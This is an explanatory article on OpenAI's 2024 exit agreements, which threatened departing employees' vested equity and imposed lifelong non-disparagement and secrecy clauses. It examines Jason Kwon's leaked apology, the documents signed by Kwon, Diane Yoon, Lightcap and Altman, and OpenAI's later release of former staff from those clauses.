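# OpenAI's internal apology of May 2024 over its exit documents, and the letters Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon had signed

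## What did OpenAI ask of employees who left?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, had departing employees sign a promise never to criticise it, and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed this on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised publicly the next day. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised to staff in an internal message that leaked to Vox. On 22 May, Vox reported the message and published exit papers that Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of HR, had signed.

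### Equity as pay

In 2024, OpenAI was a private company valued at about $80 billion. Its equity had no open market, unlike Google stock, which employees can sell on any trading day. Piper wrote in a second report for Vox, published on 22 May, that OpenAI employees often expected equity to make up most of their total pay. This arrangement is common in tech, where, as Business Insider described it, workers take a lower starting salary for a chance at millions later.

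OpenAI employees received equity as units in a holding company, called profit participation units (PPUs), which they earned, or "vested", gradually. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), one of the holding structure's founding documents, sets a default schedule in which nothing vests during the first year, a quarter of the grant vests on the first anniversary, and the rest vests in equal monthly portions over the next three years. A person who leaves after exactly two years has vested half the grant and forfeits the other half. Nobody in this dispute objected to losing the unvested half, but staff thought of the vested half as theirs, like salary already in the bank.

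The Aestas agreement forbids holders to transfer units without the company's consent, so in practice staff who wanted cash waited for a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders may sell to approved buyers. OpenAI controls these sales because the agreement lets the company's manager, itself an OpenAI entity, set the date, the price and the number of units on sale, and choose who may take part.

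### The letter and the release

OpenAI (2024) set out its exit terms in two documents, a separation letter and a general release. Most of the letter covers routine matters such as final pay, the laptop, the key card and health insurance. The letter also states, in the middle of these items, that anyone with vested units is "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them.

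That condition predated the letter. The letter cites the agreements under which employees had received their units, and the Aestas agreement contains the same rule. If a departing employee does not deliver a general release within 60 days, the company cancels their units, including vested ones. The cancellation takes effect from the day of departure, and the employee must return any payouts received on the units since then. A new recruit could therefore have found the rule on joining, but not the text they would later have to sign.

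In ordinary legal use, a general release waives a departing employee's right to sue over anything that happened during the job. The Aestas agreement describes it in roughly those terms, as a release of claims relating to the company up to the date of departure, and does not mention speech there. But it also requires the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left the drafting to OpenAI.

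OpenAI drafted a contract of 25 numbered paragraphs. It contains a broad waiver of legal claims, covering discrimination, breach of contract, defamation, retaliation against whistleblowers, and claims the employee does not yet know about. It also imposes obligations unrelated to lawsuits.

In paragraph 14, the non-disparagement clause, the employee agrees not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party about OpenAI or its officers, directors, investors and affiliates, in a manner reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. The clause makes no exception for true statements, and OpenAI makes no matching promise about the employee. The clause also has no end date, which is why Piper described the ban as lasting for life.

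Paragraph 10 requires the employee to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". The employee may tell only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and is liable if a spouse or parent reveals the terms. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it. Her reading is slightly broader than the text, which covers only the terms and the settlement amount, but a former employee would probably have had to reveal a term to explain their silence.

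Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI establishes a breach, it may recover whatever the employee received under the agreement, including equity, along with damages and legal fees. Employees who signed therefore remained at risk of losing their units for as long as the promises lasted.

A signer could still take a charge or information to a government agency (but gave up any money that might result), obey a court order, disclose sexual harassment, and use any rights under federal labour law that an employee cannot sign away. Under paragraph 1, employees would keep their vested units in exchange for signing. The release offered no severance pay or other money.

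### Seven days to sign

The separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the particular release OpenAI offered became void if they did not sign it within seven days. The two deadlines do not strictly conflict, because an employee could still sign a different release within the 60 days. But OpenAI had to approve the text, so an employee who missed the seven-day deadline depended on OpenAI to issue another release.

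In two cases Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign the release, which is little time to find a lawyer and get advice on it. Vox also published parts of the emails that followed when employees asked for longer. One asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that the release had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that "we're just doing things by the book".

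Most people signed. One who hired a lawyer instead later received papers with a different threat. OpenAI had first told him that it could cancel his units. Now it told him that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events", or in any other sale the company might arrange while it remained private, which would leave him with units he had no way to sell.

When Vox asked about this tactic, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. This reply covers people who join competitors, but leaves open whether a person who refused to sign could sell. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat.

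A hypothetical departing employee might have had $2 million at stake, before tax, in vested units valued at the latest tender price.

| Her choice | OpenAI threatens to cancel her units | OpenAI threatens to bar her from tender offers |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and stay silent | Keeps the units; can sell if OpenAI admits her to a tender offer | Same |
| Sign, then criticise OpenAI | OpenAI can try to recover the units, plus damages and legal fees | Same |
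| Refuse to sign | Loses the whole $2 million after 60 days | Still owns $2 million on paper, but cannot sell while OpenAI stays private |

Under the cancellation threat, she would lose all her units at once if she refused to sign. Even if she thinks the threat is mostly bluff, and puts the chance that OpenAI would carry it out at one in four, refusing costs her $500,000 on average. In return, she keeps a right to criticise the company that she may never want to use. An expected loss that large can keep people quiet even if OpenAI never cancels a unit.

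The threat to exclude a former employee from tender offers is harder to value, because its effect depends on when she needs the money. She may still be paid if OpenAI later lists on a stock exchange or distributes profits on the units, but that won't help if she needs a house deposit next year. OpenAI would also still have the Aestas agreement, which contains the cancellation rule and lets the company buy out a departed holder at "fair market value" whenever it chooses.

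### Was this normal, and would it have held up?

Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law about the exit documents and OpenAI's conduct around them. She quoted one, the California employment attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

In OpenAI's defense, companies often ask departing employees for a non-disparagement promise, and confidentiality clauses often cover the agreement that contains them. A lawyer who drafts such contracts defended much of the arrangement at the time, partly by arguing that people who sign without getting advice have themselves to blame. The release also looks like a reused template. Two of its paragraphs are blank, and paragraph 11 refers to a non-competition obligation that appears nowhere else in the text.

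In practice, though, a company that wants silence usually pays for it with severance the leaver would not otherwise get, whereas OpenAI was offering people units they already owned. The seven-day deadline is also hard to defend. The same lawyer thought it was far too short and that 21 days was more typical.

The main doubt about whether the clauses were enforceable comes from basic contract law. A promise binds only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration, and letting people keep what they already own gives them little. OpenAI could answer that nobody owned the units outright, because the grant had always required a general release on departure.

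What a leaver had to sign depends on what "a general release" means. If it means any document OpenAI finds acceptable, employees had agreed on joining to sign something with no limit on its contents, and could keep their vested units only as long as OpenAI's demands were reasonable. A court might well object to that, because Delaware, where Aestas is registered, does not let a company of this type contract out of the implied duty of good faith. If the phrase means only a waiver of claims, a leaver could have signed a plain waiver and kept both the units and the freedom to speak. The second reading fits the wording of the Aestas agreement better, but a leaver who relied on it would have risked losing the units.

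California law governs the release. Section 12964.5 of the state's Government Code makes a term in a separation agreement unenforceable if it stops an employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. If a non-disparagement clause restricts talk about workplace conditions, the section also requires a statement that the employee may still disclose such acts, which OpenAI's release lacks. The section gives departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer, and OpenAI's one-week deadline would normally satisfy that. Workers aged 40 or over had a stronger complaint, because the release also waived age discrimination claims. For such a waiver, federal law requires at least 21 days to consider the offer and something of value beyond what the worker is already owed.

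In February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise, ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that a Michigan hospital had broken the law just by offering furloughed staff severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The decision rests on workers' right to discuss their working conditions with each other and with outsiders, and it generally does not cover managers and supervisors. OpenAI's release expressly preserves labour rights that employees cannot waive, so the company could at least argue that it complied.

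These rules protect speech about illegal conduct and working conditions. A safety researcher who thought OpenAI was being reckless with a lawful technology would have had little protection from them and would have had to rely on the argument about consideration. Testing that argument was expensive, because the release sends disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco and, where the law allows, makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees.

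### How the terms came out

The secrecy clause bound people who signed, so someone who had not signed was the obvious person to speak publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in the spring of 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI systems generally smarter than humans). He refused the exit agreement. Fortune (2024) reported that he gave up his equity to avoid being bound by it, and TIME later put the amount at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated it at no less than 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, but he could say publicly that he had refused the exit terms, and he did.

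In mid-May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned as leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike at first announced only "I resigned", and outsiders began to ask why former OpenAI staff said so little. Piper reported a reason that Friday. She had seen the exit agreement and wrote that it banned criticism of OpenAI for life and required secrecy, and that anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

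OpenAI did not comment in time for publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson sent a statement saying that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign a release or a non-disparagement agreement. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." OpenAI's 2024 separation letter had told departing employees that they would lose their vested equity if they did not sign.

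## What did the apology say, and who sent it?

On 18 May 2024, the day after the first Vox report, Sam Altman apologised on X for the threat to vested equity. Vox reported on 22 May that some of OpenAI's other executives had echoed the apology in internal messages. One of these messages, from Jason Kwon, leaked. Vox quoted two sentences of it and paraphrased one other point. No more of the text seems to have come out since.

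### What Kwon wrote

Kwon told staff, "The team did catch this ~month ago," and then took the blame for the delay: "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me." Vox paraphrased Kwon as saying that the provision had been in place since 2019, but Kwon's exact wording is unknown. The unpublished part of the message might explain who drafted the provision or announce changes to it, but the two quoted sentences don't show that Kwon did either.

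In the first sentence, "this" almost certainly refers to the clawback provision, the clause that let OpenAI cancel vested units. Vox's paraphrase calls it "the provision", just after quoting Altman on "a provision about potential equity cancellation". The date fits too. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the LessWrong forum from around the end of May 2024, traces OpenAI's lifelong bans on criticism back to at least 2017. A former employee who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was still only a nonprofit, replied that staff like them had no equity, so their exit agreement contained no threat to take any, and that the equity threat applies only to post-2019 employees. The ban on criticism is therefore older than the clawback provision, and Kwon's published sentences don't deal with it.

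"Catch" suggests a mistake, and Kwon accepted responsibility for its going unnoticed for about five years. That admission is significant, given how many people left OpenAI in that time (the LessWrong post estimates that more than 500 may have signed exit agreements since 2017), but it is narrow. Kwon didn't admit in either sentence to writing, approving or using the provision. Kwon didn't deny knowing about it, either. Piper treated both Altman and Kwon as claiming ignorance, which is a fair inference from "catch", but only Altman explicitly wrote that he hadn't known.

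Vox gives no date for the message. Kwon probably sent it between 18 and 22 May, because Piper described it as an echo of Altman's apology and published it on 22 May. The team's discovery, a month earlier, would have been around 18 to 22 April, although the "~" allows for a week or so either way.

OpenAI also told staff something on 22 May. Its statement to the press that day opens "As we shared with employees today". This could refer to the Kwon message, since the dates fit, but it could also refer to a separate notice or an early copy of the memo OpenAI sent to former employees on 23 May. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that the company shared that memo with current staff as well.

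### Did Diane Yoon write it too?

Vox, which had the leaked text, attributes the message to Kwon alone. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) and Windows Central's *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices* do too, but both were repeating Vox. People sometimes credit the message to Kwon and Diane Yoon together, but no known source supports this. The mix-up probably began with Vox's next paragraph, which mentions that Yoon signed a separation letter along with Kwon.

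Yoon's departure makes joint authorship unlikely in any case. Fast Company's *OpenAI resignations are reaching an alarming level* reported that Yoon, one of OpenAI's longest-serving managers, had resigned as vice president of people at the start of May. A joint apology would have required her to write to staff about company policy more than two weeks after she left. The article appeared in the week Ilya Sutskever announced his exit, so her resignation was already public when Altman apologised. Fast Company found no stated reason for it, and no report connects it with the exit terms. If Kwon's "~month" is about right, Yoon was probably still at OpenAI when the team noticed the provision.

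Yoon was not the only senior person in HR that spring. Reuters' *OpenAI says its chief people officer Julia Villagra will depart* cites Villagra's LinkedIn profile, which gives February 2024 as the date Villagra joined as head of human resources. OpenAI therefore still had a head of HR when Kwon wrote to staff, but no report connects Villagra with the message either.

Kwon had reason to send the apology alone. Before becoming chief strategy officer, Kwon had been OpenAI's general counsel, its top lawyer, and Business Insider still gave both titles in May 2024. Kwon had also written to staff about legal trouble before. Fortune (2024) reported on 1 March that Kwon had answered Elon Musk's claims in an internal memo after Musk, a co-founder who had left, sued the company at the end of February. A general counsel's department would normally draft or check an exit contract, so "on me" was probably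 more than politeness. That doesn't show that Kwon wrote the provision, though, and OpenAI has not publicly named the person who drafted it in 2019.

### Four statements in five days

Kwon also commented for Vox's 22 May report. Piper had asked OpenAI whether and how the clawback clauses could have got into the holding company's founding papers without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied with an apology "for the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us" but did not answer the question. OpenAI separately emailed Vox a short company statement, and Piper added a fuller version to the article that evening.

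The table compares these texts with Altman's post and the Kwon message. A dash means that the published words contain nothing on the point.

| | Altman's post, 18 May | Kwon message, about 18–22 May | Kwon's comment to Vox, 22 May | Company statement, 22 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has OpenAI ever taken back vested equity? | Never | – | – | Never |
| When did the provision begin? | – | 2019, in Vox's paraphrase | – | – |
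| When did staff notice it? | Repairs had been under way for "the past month or so" | About a month earlier | – | – |
| Who takes the blame? | Altman, for the provision | Kwon, for the delay in finding it | "We" | "We" |
| What will OpenAI do? | Leave vested equity alone if people refuse to sign; fix old agreements for those who contact Altman | – | "Fix this", with no details | Drop non-disparagement clauses from the standard papers; release former staff unless the clause was mutual |

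Altman and Kwon both used the phrase "on me", but for different failings. Altman took the blame for a provision that "should never have been something we had in any documents or communication", and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Kwon took the blame for the provision going unnoticed for years. Together, the apologies describe an oversight, and neither man wrote that anyone at OpenAI had chosen the provision on purpose.

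The two accounts agree on timing, since a team that noticed the problem in the second half of April could have spent "the past month or so" fixing it. But Altman didn't say when he learned of the provision, and Kwon wrote only that "the team" had caught the problem, without naming anyone on it or anyone they told. If Altman first heard of it from the Vox report, his staff had spent about a month rewriting a contract that threatened people's equity without telling him. If they told him in April, "i did not know" can only refer to the years before that, and he apologized publicly weeks after he found out.

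Altman and the company said that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, and no known case contradicts them. But as Piper pointed out in Vox, OpenAI could shut a former employee out of every tender offer and still truthfully say it had taken nothing back.

### Who promised what

Altman's post promised that people would keep their vested equity even if they refused to sign a separation agreement or a non-disparagement clause. Anyone worried about an old agreement could contact him, he wrote, and "we'll fix that too". This helped people who had not yet signed more than those who had. Altman didn't release anyone from agreements they had already signed, so a former employee bound by one who wanted to criticise OpenAI would first have had to raise it with him.

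The company went further on 22 May. In the short version of its statement, it told Vox that it was "identifying and reaching out to" people who had signed a standard exit agreement, to confirm that their equity was safe and to release them from the non-disparagement clause without their having to ask. The fuller version added the exception for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had made the same promise in return. It also said OpenAI was taking the clause out of the standard papers for future leavers. Piper called this "a huge step forward" from Altman's post.

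It is unclear how far OpenAI had got with removing the clauses that evening. The text Vox printed has "We're removing" them, while the version sent to Business Insider, which Windows Central reproduced, has "We'll remove" them. Both end with an apology for "only changing this language now".

The published part of the Kwon message contains none of these commitments. In the comment to Vox, Kwon said only that OpenAI had been working on a fix "as quickly as possible". Anyone who writes that Kwon's leaked apology freed former employees from their agreements has conflated it with the company's statement.

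### What all four left out

None of the four published texts mentions the duty to keep the release's terms secret. The company's statement covers only "nondisparagement". A former employee freed from that obligation alone could criticise OpenAI but might still hesitate to explain why they had kept quiet until then.

The apology also left out tender offers, which was the more expensive omission for anyone holding units. OpenAI promised to change its "departure process" and "departure paperwork", but did not offer to amend the Aestas agreement, which lets the company choose who may sell. Piper wrote in Vox that OpenAI should commit to letting people sell whether or not they had signed the exit documents or criticised the company.

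Former employees saw the same gap. In late May, one of them emailed OpenAI questions that he thought it had to answer before staff could feel safe from retaliation, and showed the correspondence to CNBC. He asked whether OpenAI would exclude anyone from tender events "under any circumstances", and if so, which ones. He also asked whether it would ever force former employees to sell their units back at "fair market value". Former employees told CNBC that each time they received units, they had to send the US tax authority a document giving the fair market value as $0. Some had asked OpenAI whether they could therefore lose all their units for no payment.

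When CNBC published its report on 11 June, he had received no answer. OpenAI told CNBC that it was replying to individual inquiries and had never required anyone to sell at $0. A spokesperson also broadened the assurance about past sales that OpenAI had given Vox in May, so that it covered all eligible staff, past and present, whatever they had "signed at departure". This was more reassuring than anything in the May statements, but it was heavily qualified, because OpenAI decides who is eligible.

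The explanations made things worse for at least one employee, who resigned in early June. He told colleagues on Slack that the news about the clawback provision had left him "shocked and angered", and added, "after fully hearing leadership's responses, my trust in them has been completely broken". He tagged Altman and asked how Altman expected people to trust him to develop AGI safely when he had failed at "the much more basic task" of not threatening departing employees.

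## Do the signed documents contradict the apology?

The signed documents undercut the apology, though they don't prove that any one executive lied. Vox published the separation letter signed by Kwon and Diane Yoon, a general release signed by Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and the Aestas agreement, signed by Sam Altman. Piper wrote that the signatures "complicate" the executives' claim of ignorance, and the signatures alone don't support a much stronger conclusion.

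### What each executive signed

Yoon signed the separation letter as its sender. Kwon signed under the words "Received and Acknowledged by", as general counsel for OpenAI GP, the OpenAI entity that manages Aestas. The published copy gives only the year, 2024, but Yoon resigned at the start of May, so both probably signed before then. The letter is two pages long, and four of its eleven paragraphs are about units. In the key sentence, OpenAI told the departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

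The letter's next paragraph probably explains why Kwon had to sign. Under the Aestas agreement, the 60 days run from a person's withdrawal as a member, and the company may, but doesn't have to, treat a departing employee as withdrawn. In the letter, the manager "hereby deems" the leaver a "Withdrawn Member" from their last day. Kwon signed for the manager, so his signature probably made the declaration official and started the 60-day countdown.

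The letter doesn't mention the ban on criticism. It refers only to "a release of claims agreement", which OpenAI would provide later. Kwon's and Yoon's signatures therefore connect them to the threat against equity, but don't show that either had seen the terms on speech.

Vox reported that Lightcap had signed the general release, which contained those terms. The release took effect only once both sides had signed it, so someone had to sign every copy for OpenAI. Its first numbered paragraph lists only one thing the employee gets in return: the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date".

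The heading of that paragraph calls this OpenAI's "consideration", its side of the bargain, but a promise to do what you already have to do usually doesn't count as consideration. An employer who owes a worker last month's wages can't use those wages as payment for a new promise. In paragraph 2 the employee also agrees that the units are the "entire amount of monetary consideration". Anyone who read the first page of the release would have seen that OpenAI was offering departing employees only equity they had already earned.

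Altman signed the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, in three places, once for the manager and twice for the members under a power of attorney. He therefore agreed, on behalf of both the company and the members, to terms that let OpenAI reduce a non-signer's units "to zero" and gave the manager power over tender offers.

The agreement also lets the company cancel units when no deadline has been missed. The company can remove a member if it decides in good faith that keeping them would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and can then cancel all their units "at the sole and absolute discretion of the Company". The wording doesn't require a dismissal, so OpenAI could arguably have used this clause against someone who resigned, although Vox described it as covering employees the company terminates.

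### When did OpenAI notice the problem?

Kwon's "~month ago" puts the discovery at roughly 18 to 22 April 2024. According to a different chronology that circulated in late May, OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February and begun updating its papers in April, and Lightcap signed a document with the old language as late as 29 April. Commentators credited the 29 April document to Piper, but her Vox report mentions neither February nor 29 April, and the release published with it has the day and month removed. Those two dates are weaker evidence than the documents themselves.

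| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The clawback provision begins | Kwon message, in Vox's paraphrase |
| 10 April 2023 | Altman signs the Aestas agreement | The agreement |
| January to early May 2024 | Yoon and Kwon sign the published separation letter | The letter; months inferred from Yoon's departure |
| February 2024 | OpenAI notices the problem | Second-hand |
| Spring 2024 | OpenAI refuses a leaver an extra week to review the papers | Email quoted in Vox |
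| April 2024 | OpenAI starts updating the papers | Second-hand, but fits Altman's post |
| About 18–22 April 2024 | "The team" catches the provision | Kwon message |
| 29 April 2024 | Lightcap signs a document with the old language | Second-hand |
| 17 May 2024 | Piper's first report appears | The report |

Whether the signed documents contradict the apology depends a lot on how loosely Kwon meant "~month". If he meant anything from three to six weeks, OpenAI caught the problem between about 6 April and 1 May. Near the end of that range, Lightcap could have signed on 29 April before anyone had noticed it. If OpenAI caught it around 20 April, the company was still using the old language more than a week later. Redrafting a contract can easily take a week, but OpenAI could have emailed the people who were leaving before then to tell them their vested equity was safe.

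February is much harder to reconcile with the message, because nobody would call three months "~month". Perhaps Kwon used "catch" to mean the start of repairs, or perhaps colleagues noticed the problem in February and Kwon's team heard about it in April. Either explanation would make the sentence true, but it would also mean that someone at OpenAI knew about the problem for about two months while the company kept sending the old papers, and ignorance could not excuse the papers sent in that time. The refusal to give a leaver another week might well have fallen in the same period.

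Even on Kwon's own dates, the published letter is awkward, because the "catch" concerned something he personally signed. He signed the letter in 2024, at most about four months before the catch and possibly after it.

### Could Kwon and Yoon have signed without knowing?

A signature on the letter shows that the text reached the signer, or at least someone authorized to sign for them, but not that the signer read it, let alone designed the policy behind it. Executives sign many standard forms, and companies often add signatures electronically. The release, with its blank paragraphs, looks like a reused template. Departing employees even had to promise not to interfere with OpenAI's "portfolio companies", a term that suits an investment firm better than an AI lab.

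This defence is weaker for the letter than for the release. The letter is short, and the sentence about keeping units is in plain English. Most of the other paragraphs are routine, so a lawyer skimming the page would probably have noticed the ones about equity. Kwon signed as OpenAI's top lawyer, and Yoon ran the department that handled departures.

OpenAI had threatened departing employees' equity for about five years, which gave its executives many chances to notice. If Kwon and Yoon signed these letters regularly, each would have had to miss the same sentence every time to remain unaware of the threat. But people read a form less carefully after they have seen many copies, and nobody has published how many letters either of them signed.

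OpenAI's response to objections is better evidence that somebody understood the threat. After one departing employee challenged the legality of the arrangement, OpenAI sent him new papers that threatened to exclude him from tender offers. In passages Vox quoted, OpenAI described signing as "required by company policy". Since the new papers followed his challenge, whoever wrote them had presumably read the old ones. A legal challenge over that much money would normally reach the general counsel's department, but no published document shows that Kwon dealt with it.

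The equity terms don't look copied from someone else's template, either. Paragraphs 1, 2, 3 and 11 of the release refer to equity. The cancellation rule in the Aestas agreement has three limits on what a release may take away, including one that protects a leaver's right to indemnification, so somebody had thought about how the rule should work. The 2023 agreement was also a restatement of an earlier one, so OpenAI's lawyers had at least one good opportunity to drop the rule after 2019.

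My best guess at an innocent explanation is that Kwon read the letter and thought it was normal. Companies often ask departing employees for a release, and OpenAI's contracts had tied one to vested units for years. The representative who told a departing employee that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book" may have believed it. Under this explanation, the team already knew about the provision but only realized in April that it was indefensible. Kwon's message would then be literally true but misleading, because "catch" suggests that people had overlooked a policy they had in fact accepted.

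OpenAI held departing employees to a stricter standard. In paragraph 9 of the release, the employee confirms that they have read the agreement and understand "the terms and consequences". Employees had seven days to read and understand it, and could not later claim that they had signed a standard form without reading it.

Unlike Kwon, Yoon is not known to have made any public claim about the exit papers. She didn't make the apology, so her signature can't contradict it. Her signature is evidence that the head of HR had the threat in front of her, and Lightcap's signature on the release is the same kind of evidence about him.

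### What did Altman know?

Altman made the plainest denial, "i did not know this was happening". Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the leaked papers "suggest Altman did know". That suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence against him is the Aestas agreement, which is weaker proof of knowledge than the separation letter would have been. The cancellation rule is on page 51 of a dense contract, and a chief executive could easily sign such a contract relying on a lawyer's summary.

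Altman's wording may also be consistent with the agreement he signed. His post refers to a provision in "our previous exit docs", and the Aestas agreement is a founding document that doesn't mention non-disparagement. He could have known that the holding company had the power to cancel units without knowing that HR was using it to threaten people who left. OpenAI could have drawn this distinction when Piper asked whether his denial contradicted the clauses above his signature, but Vox reported that the company did not respond.

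I'm not convinced by the argument, made by some of Altman's defenders, that he was too shrewd to have approved terms that would cause such a scandal once they came out. The release required secrecy, and OpenAI kept the terms out of the news for about five years. A shrewd executive might have expected them to stay secret.

In a court declaration in April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his involvement in them. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that the three-page declaration accompanied a brief from twelve former staff, who opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation.

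According to Futurism, Markov's declaration was based on an all-hands meeting about the exit terms, where Altman told staff that he had not known of the non-disparagement clause, and on the documents with his signature that Vox then published. Markov is therefore a useful witness to what Altman told employees. But the reported parts of the declaration rely on the published signatures as evidence of whether Altman was telling the truth, and the agreement he signed does not contain the clause he reportedly denied knowing about.

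Markov had reasons to favor either side. He worked for a rival, but he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. The court never weighed his account as part of that brief, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the filing. She said it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues she had to decide at that stage.

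Musk's case against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, has added little on this point. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) settled many disputes over evidence, none of them about the exit terms. The closest ruling excluded social media posts of 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive, probably Jan Leike, discussed why he had left. The judge found the posts to be hearsay and irrelevant to the purpose Musk wanted them for.

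At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman whether he had a history of being "deceptive" in business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) reported that Altman defended himself as honest and trustworthy. This exchange bears on Altman's general credibility, but it doesn't show what he knew about the exit papers in 2024. Neither the exchange nor Markov's declaration is evidence about Kwon or Yoon. The jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who knew about the clawback provision.

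### How "never clawed back" can be true

The signed documents don't contradict the claim that OpenAI never took back vested equity, since they show only what it threatened to do. The threat worked on most departing employees, so OpenAI had no reason to cancel their units.

A record of no cancellations is consistent with an empty threat, but also with one that frightened nearly everyone into signing. The only way to tell which is to look at people who refused, and few of them are known. Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known, resigned only that spring. His 60 days to sign had barely run out, if at all, when Altman promised on 18 May not to take back vested equity.

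In its fuller statement to Vox, OpenAI said it had not taken away vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", which implies that some people didn't sign. Under the Aestas agreement, their units should have been cancelled automatically after 60 days. If they kept them, either OpenAI missed the deadline or someone there decided not to apply the rule. Anyone who made that decision must have known about the rule, but that person may not have been Altman, Kwon or anyone else who apologised.

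## Did OpenAI make the changes it promised?

OpenAI mostly did what it promised. Within a week of the first Vox report, it began releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism, and no former employee has publicly reported losing vested equity since. The company was slower to loosen its control over who could sell their equity, and it has not published the new contracts.

### The memo of 23 May

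On 22 May 2024, Altman and several other executives answered staff questions about the exit contract, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI wrote to former employees the next day. In the memo, which CNBC and Bloomberg both saw, it conceded that they "may have been informed" when leaving that they had to sign a release with a non-disparagement clause to keep their vested units, but it did not say that OpenAI itself had told them this.

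The memo's main promise applied whether or not the person had signed. OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company also agreed not to enforce other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms that former employees had accepted. Non-solicitation clauses typically stop people from recruiting their old colleagues. OpenAI's public statement of 22 May had not mentioned them, so here the company gave slightly more than it had publicly promised.

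Not everyone received the same text. In comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one person quoted an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". This covers the whole contract, including the secrecy clause, but states only an intention. Another person quoted an email saying that OpenAI "is releasing you" from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision. That is a firmer commitment, but it covers only those provisions.

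The secrecy clause caused trouble for a former employee who had worked at OpenAI in 2017. They wanted to announce their release, then realised they were still bound not to acknowledge the ban they had been released from. They asked HR for permission to talk about it and HR agreed, but someone less persistent might have stayed quiet.

It is harder to say when OpenAI changed the documents for future leavers. The company's statement, which Quartz reprinted, said the change was still to come, but Bloomberg's report on the staff meeting says OpenAI confirmed on 23 May that it had already removed the wording from its standard contract. OpenAI later told senators that it had updated the relevant documents in July. It may well have removed the clause in May and finished the rest of the redrafting in the summer.

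### Who confirmed their release?

Andrew Carr, who left OpenAI in 2021, posted the full memo on X and commented, "I guess that settles that," according to BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees*. Jacob Hilton, who signed about a year before the scandal, wrote that he did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out*, he added that OpenAI had since contacted him about a release. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported being released.

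Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had spent almost five years at OpenAI, publicly criticised the company the same week. She was never subject to the agreement, so her case provides little evidence about the memo.

When the LessWrong post appeared, it counted only five public confirmations, against more than 500 people who might have signed, so it suggested that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone. Kelsey Piper disagreed in the comments. She said that about half a dozen former employees had spoken to her before the memo, and all of them told her afterwards that OpenAI had released them. Many others had since confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and received no email, apart from people with mutual clauses.

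Piper's contacts were not a random sample, but she saw nothing they had in common that would have let OpenAI release them but not most others. She also thought that anyone not released would probably have told her anonymously. Hilton offered ordinary reasons for former employees' public silence: some were still deciding what to say, most didn't want to attach their names to a controversy, and many had no wish to criticise OpenAI. Piper's evidence is better than the count of public confirmations, since released employees had no duty to announce their release.

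OpenAI only partly kept its promise to people who had signed agreements before 2019. It had said it would contact former employees itself. Piper wrote that people in this group did not reliably get an email, but that OpenAI released them if they contacted HR.

### What the memo left open

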